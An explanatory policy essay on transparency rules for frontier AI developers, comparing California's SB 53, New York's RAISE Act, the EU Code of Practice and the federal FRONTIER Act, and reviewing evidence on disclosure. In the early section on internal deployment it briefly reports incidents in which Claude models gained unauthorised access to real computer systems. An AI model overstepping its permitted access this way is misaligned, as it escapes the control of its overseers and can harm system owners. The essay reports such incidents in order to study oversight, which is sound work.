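# Designing Transparency Rules for AI Developers: What to Disclose, to Whom, and at What Risk

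## What a transparency regime is and what the law now requires

In AI policy, a transparency regime is a set of rules or commitments that sets what a developer discloses, to whom, when, and how others check the disclosure. Some regimes are statutes backed by fines, while others are promises that companies made at international summits or in their own policies. Nearly all focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Voluntary promises came first, but California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws, and the European Union has begun to apply its AI Act to general-purpose models. The US Congress had passed no comparable law by the start of December 2026.

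### What developers know and outsiders do not

The case for a transparency regime starts from the fact that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer picks the training data, watches a model's abilities change over months of training, and tests versions that the public never uses, including versions without safeguards (the measures that catch or block specific harmful uses). After release, it also holds the usage logs. An outsider with a paid account can learn about the finished model by questioning it, but this provides little evidence about the developer. The outsider can't tell from the answers whether anyone tested the model for help with biological weapons, what the tests found, or whether an intruder copied the model from the company's servers.

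The imbalance is largest for internal deployment, when a company uses its own model, often for AI research and sometimes before any public release. No outsider can use the model at that stage, and outsiders may not learn of failures unless the company reports them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and the public learned of them from that report.

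Most of what developers disclose comes in one of three documents. A safety framework is the developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It covers which dangers the developer tests for, what results would count as alarming, and what the developer would do in response. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, limits and safeguards. An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as the theft of a model, and usually goes to a government office. The names vary. Anthropic calls its safety framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, while California's statute calls this kind of document a "frontier AI framework." The statute's "transparency report" contains much of the same information as a system card.

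### Four design choices

Anyone who designs a regime has to settle its content, recipients, timing and verification.

Content means which facts a developer discloses. These can include its plans, test results, failures, or descriptive facts such as a model's release date and the languages it supports. Publishing plans reveals the least, since a framework describes procedures that rivals mostly know already. Test results reveal more, because a detailed result can show competitors how strong a model is or help attackers find its weaknesses.

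A developer may disclose information to the public, a government agency, an auditor under a duty of confidence, or several of these, with a different amount of detail for each. Disclosure may be due before training starts, at internal deployment or release, at regular intervals, or by a deadline that begins when something goes wrong. Verification is whatever gives outsiders reason to believe the disclosure. In its weakest form, the company vouches for itself. A law can also penalise false statements and protect employees who expose them. It can bring in a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer and the government that tests models or reviews a developer's claims.

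A provision in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Congress has not passed, shows how the choices work together. It sets the content, recipient and timing of a disclosure: a large developer would have to send the Department of Commerce a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models. The summary would go through a confidential channel every three months, unless the two sides agreed on another schedule. For verification, another part of the bill would give licensed outside reviewers access to the records of the very largest developers. If the summary went on a public website instead, a competitor could infer that the developer has a strong model it has not announced. The developer would then have a reason to write as vaguely as the law allows, so the same content requirement would probably produce a worse document.

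This differs from releasing a model openly. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Publishing weights or code reveals the product but very little about the developer's conduct, because a company can put weights online without saying which dangers it tested for. The reverse is also common; Anthropic, for example, publishes long system cards but keeps its weights secret.

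Researchers also use "transparency" to refer to work on making a model's reasoning understandable to people, usually called interpretability research. How to do this is an unsolved scientific problem for developers as well as outsiders. A transparency regime can only make developers disclose what they already know or what the rules require them to find out. It may or may not require them to disclose findings from interpretability research.

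### The balancing test of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are an influential early statement of when a developer may withhold information. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Under Commitment VII, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six commitments, which cover risk assessment and internal accountability among other things. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase the danger or reveal business secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make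 voluntary safety commitments*, they should give the fuller detail to trusted actors such as governments.

Publication is the default, and a reason to withhold information must outweigh the benefit of publishing it. Suppose a developer finds a prompt that bypasses its safeguards against weapons questions. Publishing the exact wording would help attackers and teach the public little. Customers and regulators would still benefit from knowing that the bypass existed, how long it worked and whether the developer has fixed it, and those details would help attackers much less. The test therefore works best when applied to each detail separately, and it seldom justifies withholding all of them.

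The exception in commitment VII has two weaknesses that matter for the rules built on it. First, the grammar leaves unclear whether the proportionality test applies to risk as well as to commercial information. If it doesn't, any increase in risk excuses silence, and since almost any technical detail could help somebody do harm, developers could withhold much of what the rule is meant to make public. Applying the test to both is more sensible, but the text doesn't require it. Second, the developer decides whether the harm from disclosure is out of proportion to the benefit. Because it bears the commercial cost while everyone else gets the benefit, it will tend to overrate the cost even in good faith, and the commitment names no one who could overrule it. Later laws kept the exception as rules on redaction, the removal of sensitive passages before publication.

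### From promises to statutes

California's legislature meanwhile passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A think tank's study of the state bills that followed found that legislators had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Bills in California, New York and Michigan would all have made major developers publish what the drafters then called safety and security protocols. There were no agreed standards for how much care a developer should take. A court would need such standards to decide liability after a disaster, but a disclosure rule can take effect without them.

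Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) made that argument from inside the industry in July 2025. Agreed safety standards might take months or years, the company wrote, and evaluation methods go out of date within months, so a law that fixed particular tests would age badly. It proposed instead to fix what developers must reveal:

- The rules would cover only the largest developers. As examples of a cut-off, the company offered annual revenue of around $100 million, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.
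- Each developer would have a framework for assessing and mitigating unreasonable risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from a model that acts autonomously against its developer's intentions. It would publish the framework, subject to reasonable redaction, and certify that it was complying.
- It would publish a system card at deployment and update the card after any substantial revision of the model.
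- Lying about compliance with the framework would be against the law.

The ban on lying also extends whistleblower protection. Whistleblower statutes generally protect employees who report a breach of law, so an employee who reports that a company is ignoring its own voluntary policy may not be protected. Once it is illegal for the company to falsely claim that it complies with the policy, the existing protections cover an employee who reports the false claim.

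The proposal warrants some caution because Anthropic was drafting rules that would apply to itself. Anthropic noted that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had such frameworks, so the proposal would have required little change from them. It gave a fair reason to legislate anyway, which was that companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures as their models become more powerful, and a statute would stop them. But the developer would still write the framework, and could meet most of these duties by writing a weak one and following it. The proposal's core tenets also included no duty to report incidents and no separate channel for giving a government information that should not be public.

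California's SB 53 added both. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a way to protect the public without slowing innovation. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. Under SB 53, the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature bill analysis, 2025). The law also extends whistleblower protections. A separate, older California law, summarised in the opening digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), requires developers of generative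 AI systems offered to Californians to post documentation about their training data from January 2026.

Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York followed it closely. New York's legislature first passed a version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it nearer to SB 53, according to Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the two laws are now largely identical in scope, with some differences that still matter to companies that must comply with both. The most obvious is New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents. New York also gives oversight to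 a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, reports that it requires AI companies to submit their safety practices to an independent audit, which no other American jurisdiction does. He reads the three state laws as an apparently deliberate set, each adding to the one before. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the measures that show an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

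### How the rules compare

The European Union gets similar documents through a binding law and a voluntary code. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Companies that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, which announced its decision in July 2025, have to show by other means that they comply with the Act. The table compares the Code's chapter on safety and security with the Californian and New York laws.

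| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | The same lines for computing and revenue | Signatories whose models carry "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
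| What the developer publishes | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new frontier model | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What goes only to government | Incident reports; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Much as in California, plus a registration statement | The full framework, the full report on each model, and incident reports |
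| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |

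California's law and the Code differ most in who mainly receives the disclosures. California relies on the public, in the hope that researchers, journalists and customers will read what developers post. The Code relies on the European Commission's AI Office, which receives full documents, while the public gets summaries, and only in some cases. The public may therefore see less under the Code than under California's law, even though the regulator sees more.

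A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for a company of that size. If SB 53 changes how large developers behave, it will mostly be because they fear embarrassment, exposure by employees, and courts or customers using a documented false statement against them.

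All these rules also use a count of computing operations to decide who is covered. Operations are easy to count but track danger only roughly. The Carnegie Endowment reports the worry that such rules can miss smaller models that reach concerning capabilities through more efficient training. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it catches more of these models but also covers some that pose little danger. California's heavier duties also depend on revenue, so a well-funded company that has trained a very capable model but sells little escapes them.

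### Where federal proposals stand

Federal action since 2025 has mainly targeted the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 then set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws by implication. None of these measures is a statute, and Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy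 Information Center, argues that neither a president nor the Commission has the power to displace state law this way.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) also signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It is voluntary, like the 2024 Seoul commitments, so a signatory that ignores it breaks no law.

The most developed proposal for binding federal rules is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) called the sections on frontier models the most important part for many developers. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan then split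 the draft into separate bills because a single bill might have had to pass through as many as eight committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act and shows that it went to committee on 23 July.

Its disclosure rules broadly follow California's. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, the threshold is also 10^26 operations, including those used in later substantial modifications of a model. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

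The duties increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a framework, explain any material change to it within 30 days, and pay for a yearly compliance audit. "Very large" developers, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would face ongoing review by licensed outside organisations. Because the bill combines a spending threshold with a low revenue threshold, it would cover some heavily funded companies that fall below California's revenue threshold.

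The US House of Representatives bill is tougher than California's law in other ways. Its fines for breaking the disclosure and outside-review duties are also capped at $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation, so a report that arrives 30 days late could cost $30 million. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That power goes beyond transparency, but confidential reports are of little use to an agency that can't act on the dangers they describe. The bill is less flexible on coverage. Commerce could raise the computing and revenue thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so if cheaper training methods produced dangerous models below the thresholds, only Congress could extend the rules to cover them.

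The fight over the bill has been about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Section 9 of the July text would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois statutes. States would keep generally applicable law, rules for those who use AI systems, protections for minors, and control over their own purchasing. The section has no expiry date. Critics sometimes object to a three-year freeze on state law in the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year limit comes from the June draft, where it applied to state laws on how developers build models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia raised this objection on a panel.

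The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that turns Section 9 into a floor, so the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public more. She had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

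Industry objects that a floor leaves companies with as many rulebooks as before. On the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for a single national approach and warned that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. His clearest example of a conflict came from online safety, where some laws require age checks but also restrict the personal data needed for them. Disclosure duties rarely conflict in this way. A developer can write one framework to the strictest standard, post it once, and report every incident within the shortest deadline. The frontier laws also exempt nearly all small businesses. Differing definitions of an incident would still create work, so the objection has some merit, but it is weaker for transparency rules than for most others.

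Fiefia argues that Congress should leave room for the states because the technology moves faster than Congress. He plans to reintroduce his Utah bill on safety protocols and incident reports in the coming session. The federal timetable partly supports his argument. If H.R. 9925 has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Trahan or another member would have to reintroduce it.

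## How disclosure produces benefits, and when it fails to

A disclosure rule reduces risk only if a developer discloses a fact, someone who can use it understands it and acts on it, and the developer changes its conduct in response. Suppose a system card reveals that a developer spent only two days testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks. A security researcher has to read that line and know that two days is too short. She then has to criticise the company publicly, advise a client not to buy from it, or alert a regulator. The company has to care enough about the criticism, the lost sale or the regulator to test for longer next time. If any of these steps fails, the rule will probably do little to reduce risk.

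### Where the chain breaks

Most of what researchers know about this chain comes from older disclosure rules. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared fifteen American and three international policies, such as nutrition labels and drinking-water reports, that make companies or public bodies reveal particular facts for a particular purpose. They call this targeted transparency, to distinguish it from freedom-of-information laws, which open up government records in general. The frontier AI laws are a form of targeted transparency.

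Fung and colleagues began as sceptics of disclosure policies and came to think that some clearly worked while others were costly failures. The ones that worked gave people facts they wanted, at a time and in a form that let them act. An earlier paper, *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006), compared eight American policies and argued for a stricter condition, that the information must enter the everyday decisions of both the people who use it and the organisations that disclose it.

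Disclosure can fail because the rule leaves out important information. Legislators bargain over what companies must reveal, and the most useful fact may be the one that companies fought hardest to keep out. Companies can also lie or select flattering facts, a problem that verification has to address. Enron, an energy trading company that collapsed in 2001, hid huge losses from investors even though it was subject to the rules for company accounts, the oldest and most trusted disclosure system in the United States.

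Disclosure most obviously fails ordinary readers at the step of understanding. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, note that people decide by mental shortcuts, and that simple formats such as five-star car safety ratings can make complex information usable. AI developers mostly publish long technical documents instead. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on AI policy. Only 28% of users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of the policy group. The survey is weak evidence about safety frameworks, because it covered things like source citations, privacy policies and labels on AI output, and because the researchers recruited the policy group largely through personal contacts. But one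 would expect this gap if builders design disclosures for people like themselves.

Readers who understand a fact may still be unable to act on it. In 2002 the US government introduced a colour-coded scale of terrorist threat. Fung and colleagues write that when the level rose, millions of Americans were unsure how to protect themselves, and many eventually ignored the scale. Catastrophic risk from AI presents a similar difficulty. Someone who dislikes a company's safety record can switch to another chatbot, but switching won't protect her if the first company's model helps a stranger make a weapon. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, makes the general point that individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. For the gravest risks, then, disclosure matters most when it reaches people with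 leverage over the developer, such as regulators, large customers, investors or journalists, who are seldom individual consumers.

The developer's response is the hardest step to predict, and it sometimes comes before anyone has reacted to the disclosure. According to research cited by Weil and colleagues, when US law made chemical companies disclose their toxic pollution, some cut it before the public and the press had reacted. Water suppliers also acted pre-emptively when they had to report contaminants. Similarly, a developer that must list its safety tests may run one it would otherwise have skipped, because the gap would look bad. Developers do this partly because they expect competent readers, so the effect will fade if those readers never turn up.

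### Four benefits that need different readers

Arguments for transparency tend to run together four benefits that depend on different people reading different things.

Disclosure can help outsiders find errors that a developer has missed. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), a Foundation for American Innovation commentary by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher who disagreed about SB 1047, gives the example of documents that describe how a model should behave. Once a company publishes such a document, users can tell a fault from intended behaviour, and researchers can collect and study the faults.

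Disclosure can expose flaws even when most readers miss them. If twenty specialists read a test report, and each has a one in ten chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This assumes their chances are independent, which isn't quite true, since specialists share training and blind spots. The average user doesn't have to read the report, but the specialists need enough detail about methods to check the work.

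Outsiders need less detail to compare developers, but they need it in the same form from each one. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for tools other than disclosure when no agreed measures exist, and AI safety testing has few. California's law avoids the need for agreed measures by letting each developer write its own framework, but one company's "high" risk may then not mean the same as another's. Outsiders can make only fairly crude comparisons under such a law, such as whether a company tested for a danger and whether it published on time.

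Disclosure gives governments warning of dangers and evidence for later rules. Bommasani and colleagues list three ways officials can use the information: to check AI products before buying them, to judge whether current safety practices leave a gap that policy should fill, and to direct scarce enforcement staff to the developers that most need attention. None of these uses strictly requires publication, since a confidential report to an agency could serve all three if the agency employs people who can understand it.

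The last benefit is that the public can trust developers on good grounds. Disclosure is supposed to make people's trust in a company match its trustworthiness, meaning whether it is competent, honest and does what it has promised. A regime that exposes a developer for skipping its tests should therefore lower trust in that developer. A poll showing that public trust had risen after a disclosure law would be weak evidence that the law had worked, because an attractive report can raise trust in a company that doesn't deserve it. Most people will never read a system card, so they need reason to believe that independent experts have read it and would object publicly if something were wrong.

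### Evidence from restaurants and heart surgery

The most famous success is in Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to display letter grades from their hygiene inspections. The policy fits the theory very well because customers see the grade at the door while deciding where to eat. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, demand became sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illness. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, because customers moving from dirty restaurants to clean ones could not explain all of the improvement. Weil and colleagues cite this study as their evidence that some rating systems are highly effective.

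The health result has not held up. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the case in 2019 using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. They pointed out that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before Los Angeles introduced its grades, so hospital admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also found the same apparent effect in other southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading. Inspection scores did rise, but that could be because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more generous. Similarly, if serious AI incidents fell after a transparency law took effect, that alone wouldn't show that the law had worked.

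Report cards for heart surgery went wrong in a different way. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations. David Dranove and colleagues, also in 2003, used national data on Medicare patients to compare these states with others. They found that patients and hospitals were better matched, but that surgeons and hospitals also began operating more on healthier patients and less on sicker ones. On balance, the two states spent more on care and had worse results, particularly among the sickest patients.

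Every step in the chain worked here. The states disclosed a fact, people understood it and cared about it, and surgeons changed their conduct. But a surgeon can lower a published death rate either by operating better or by refusing risky patients, and refusing is easier. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon knows things about a patient that the adjustment misses.

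An AI developer that must publish how well a model performs on a test of dangerous biological knowledge can similarly lower the score either by making the model less dangerous or by testing it less thoroughly. A rule that requires only the score rewards both, so the rule should also require the developer to disclose how it got the score, including how many hours testers spent, how expert they were, and whether they tried the model with its safeguards removed.

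### What is known about AI developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the main long-running measure of AI companies' openness. A foundation model is roughly what European law calls a general-purpose model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two members of the team scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and each company could then dispute its score.

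| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Scores fell sharply between 2024 and 2025, but the two years are not comparable. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and revised the rest, often making them stricter. It also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which scored below or well below the average. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies that submitted reports also fell, from 14 to 7.

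The total score is a poor guide to openness about catastrophic risk, because every indicator counts equally. Disclosing how much water a training run used earns the same point as disclosing the level of risk at which the company would hold back a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored in the middle overall, but each met three of the five indicators on risks (60%, against an average of 32%) and four of the five on mitigations (80%, against an average of 37%). IBM scored 95 with a model that it said cost about $10 million in total, which probably puts the model far below the threshold of the American laws.

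The details show which readers companies write for. Twelve of the 13 published results on what their models could do, which help to sell the product. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only two released the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat their capability tests. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risk. This fits the theory that disclosure works when people use the information in their ordinary decisions, but the evidence is only suggestive because the sample includes just four companies that sell mainly to businesses, one of which scored only 39.

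The index does affect what companies disclose. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, the index prompted some of them to describe how they protect model weights from theft, and 8 of the 13 now do so. This is evidence of the first step in the chain, but it doesn't show that any company improved its security.

Evidence on the later steps is thin and mixed. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, and British lawmakers questioned the delay in light of the company's public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Outsiders therefore do read these documents and act when one is missing. But the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that grades AI companies on safety, gave none of them more than a C+ in its 2026 index. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI,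 Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Evaluators could detect this because the commitments were public, but years of public grading did not prevent it.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of disclosure on how safely developers behave. California's law has been in force only since January 2026, and it covers nearly all the companies that researchers would want to study. They could compare developers just above and just below its $500 million revenue threshold, but there are few of these, and they differ in many ways besides their legal duties.

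### The California Report's argument for publication

Bommasani and colleagues accept that the effects of transparency are diffuse and hard to measure. They argue for public disclosure largely because citizens, journalists, academics and campaign groups are often the first to identify a technology's harms, especially when government has few staff to look for them. They conclude that policy should often favour publication over reports to officials alone, though a government agency or certified auditor may sometimes be the better recipient.

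The report supports this with two examples. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a mild one-line warning on each packet. The full record came out through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years. Similarly, energy companies modelled global warming fairly accurately decades ago but cast doubt on it in public.

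Independent scientists had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in the 1950s, so the public already had the basic fact. Early disclosure of the tobacco companies' internal research would still have made their denials much harder to sustain. This benefit may be larger for AI, because outsiders cannot run the equivalent of a population study on a model that a company uses only internally. But the tobacco case also shows that an industry with enough money can create doubt about facts that are already public. Bommasani and colleagues draw the same lesson and call transparency necessary but insufficient without independent verification.

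They also expect disclosure to create a "race to the top". If each company's safety measures are public and independently checked, a company that falls behind will attract scrutiny. The 2025 index gives some reason to doubt this, because five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked next to each other in the middle of its table. Wan and colleagues infer that such companies want to avoid a humiliating rank but gain little from a high one. Public comparison may therefore set a minimum standard without leading companies to go far beyond it. That minimum would still be worth having, particularly if the weakest developers met it.

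Rishi Bommasani co-leads the index, was a lead writer of the California Report, and helped to write the EU Code of Practice. The report also relies on the index to show where companies are opaque. The main measurement, an influential argument and one of the main sets of rules all owe a good deal to him, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

### Objections to relying on disclosure

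A common complaint is that disclosure becomes a formality, in which lawyers learn which phrases satisfy the rule and each year's document repeats the last. Fung and colleagues support this complaint with their finding that transparency systems were more likely to weaken than to improve. In early editions of the AI index, a company could earn a point for describing its model's abilities with a phrase as vague as "text generation". The index's researchers responded by asking which abilities the developer had specifically trained for.

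Legislators can revise their rules in the same way, though more slowly. Fung and colleagues found that the disclosure systems that grew stronger had organised groups representing the information's users, some benefit for at least some of the disclosers, and content that people could understand. AI has such groups, and companies that sell to cautious businesses get some benefit from openness, but AI disclosure is weakest on the third condition, understandable content. The FRONTIER Act's duty to explain material changes to a framework would help, because a reader can judge a list of changes much faster than a whole document.

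In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more broadly that mandated disclosure fails almost everywhere, because people face too many disclosures, read few of them and understand fewer. Each new requirement looks sensible alone, but together they are more than people can absorb. The argument fits most people's experience with website terms of service.

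*Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, one of two replies published in law journals, distinguishes disclosures with static aims, which help people choose among the products on offer, from those with dynamic aims, which push sellers to offer better ones. It argues that each kind needs its own test of success. Frontier AI rules mostly have dynamic aims, so they can succeed even if nearly every customer ignores the disclosures, as long as a few capable readers make the developer uncomfortable. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point still matters for how the documents are written, because even experts have limited time and can miss the one alarming result in a 200-page report. A short standard summary, followed by the technical detail, would solve most of this problem.

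*Disclosure as Distribution* replies that some supporters of disclosure think companies owe people information out of respect for their autonomy, whether or not people use it. On that view, a disclosure doesn't fail just because it changes no one's decisions. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly says people have a basic democratic right to know the goals that developers train into powerful models. This argument seems right for the principles that govern a system millions of people depend on. It is much less convincing for the details of a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities, because nobody's autonomy suffers if only experts see the results.

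The most serious objection is that disclosure takes the place of stronger rules. A legislature that passes a transparency law can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies that would fight a safety standard will accept a reporting duty. California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53 could be read this way. Weil and colleagues say a ban may be better when disclosure would leave some people exposed to an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* reviews environmental disclosure rules and finds that they often fail to change behaviour. Contrary to the usual theory, persuasion and market pressure did not drive improvement, and the rules that worked through legal mechanisms showed the most promise.

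The usual reply is that nobody yet knows which stronger rules to write. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that early rules may entrench bad policy, while delay leaves people exposed. They present SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that better rules would need, and say the law should not be "the final chapter". This is a good answer for tests and technical standards, which go out of date quickly, but a weaker one for measures that need little further evidence, such as securing model weights against theft.

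The reply also depends on legislators revisiting the issue. A disclosure law leads to stronger rules only if an official is assigned to read what developers file and the legislature keeps the power to act on it. For both conditions, the preemption clause in the July text of the FRONTIER Act matters more than the wording of any framework, because it would have stopped states from acting on much of what their own disclosure laws revealed.

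## Information that could help people misuse a model

Outsiders can check a developer's safety tests only if they know how the tests worked, but some of that detail could also help someone misuse the model. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to withhold it. Bostrom listed such hazards without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, and he thought that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard.

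Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create what Bostrom calls a data hazard. An idea hazard can arise without such detail, because showing that something is possible can encourage a capable group to attempt it. An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public, because an attacker with many options benefits from learning which ones worry experts. A developer has no reason to put dangerous data in a system card, but the other two hazards are harder to avoid. If a developer reports that its model is unusually good at one step of a weapons project, readers learn which step the model could help with, even if the report gives no instructions.

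### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain what determines whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics drew on arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the critics had borrowed conclusions that depend on special features of software.

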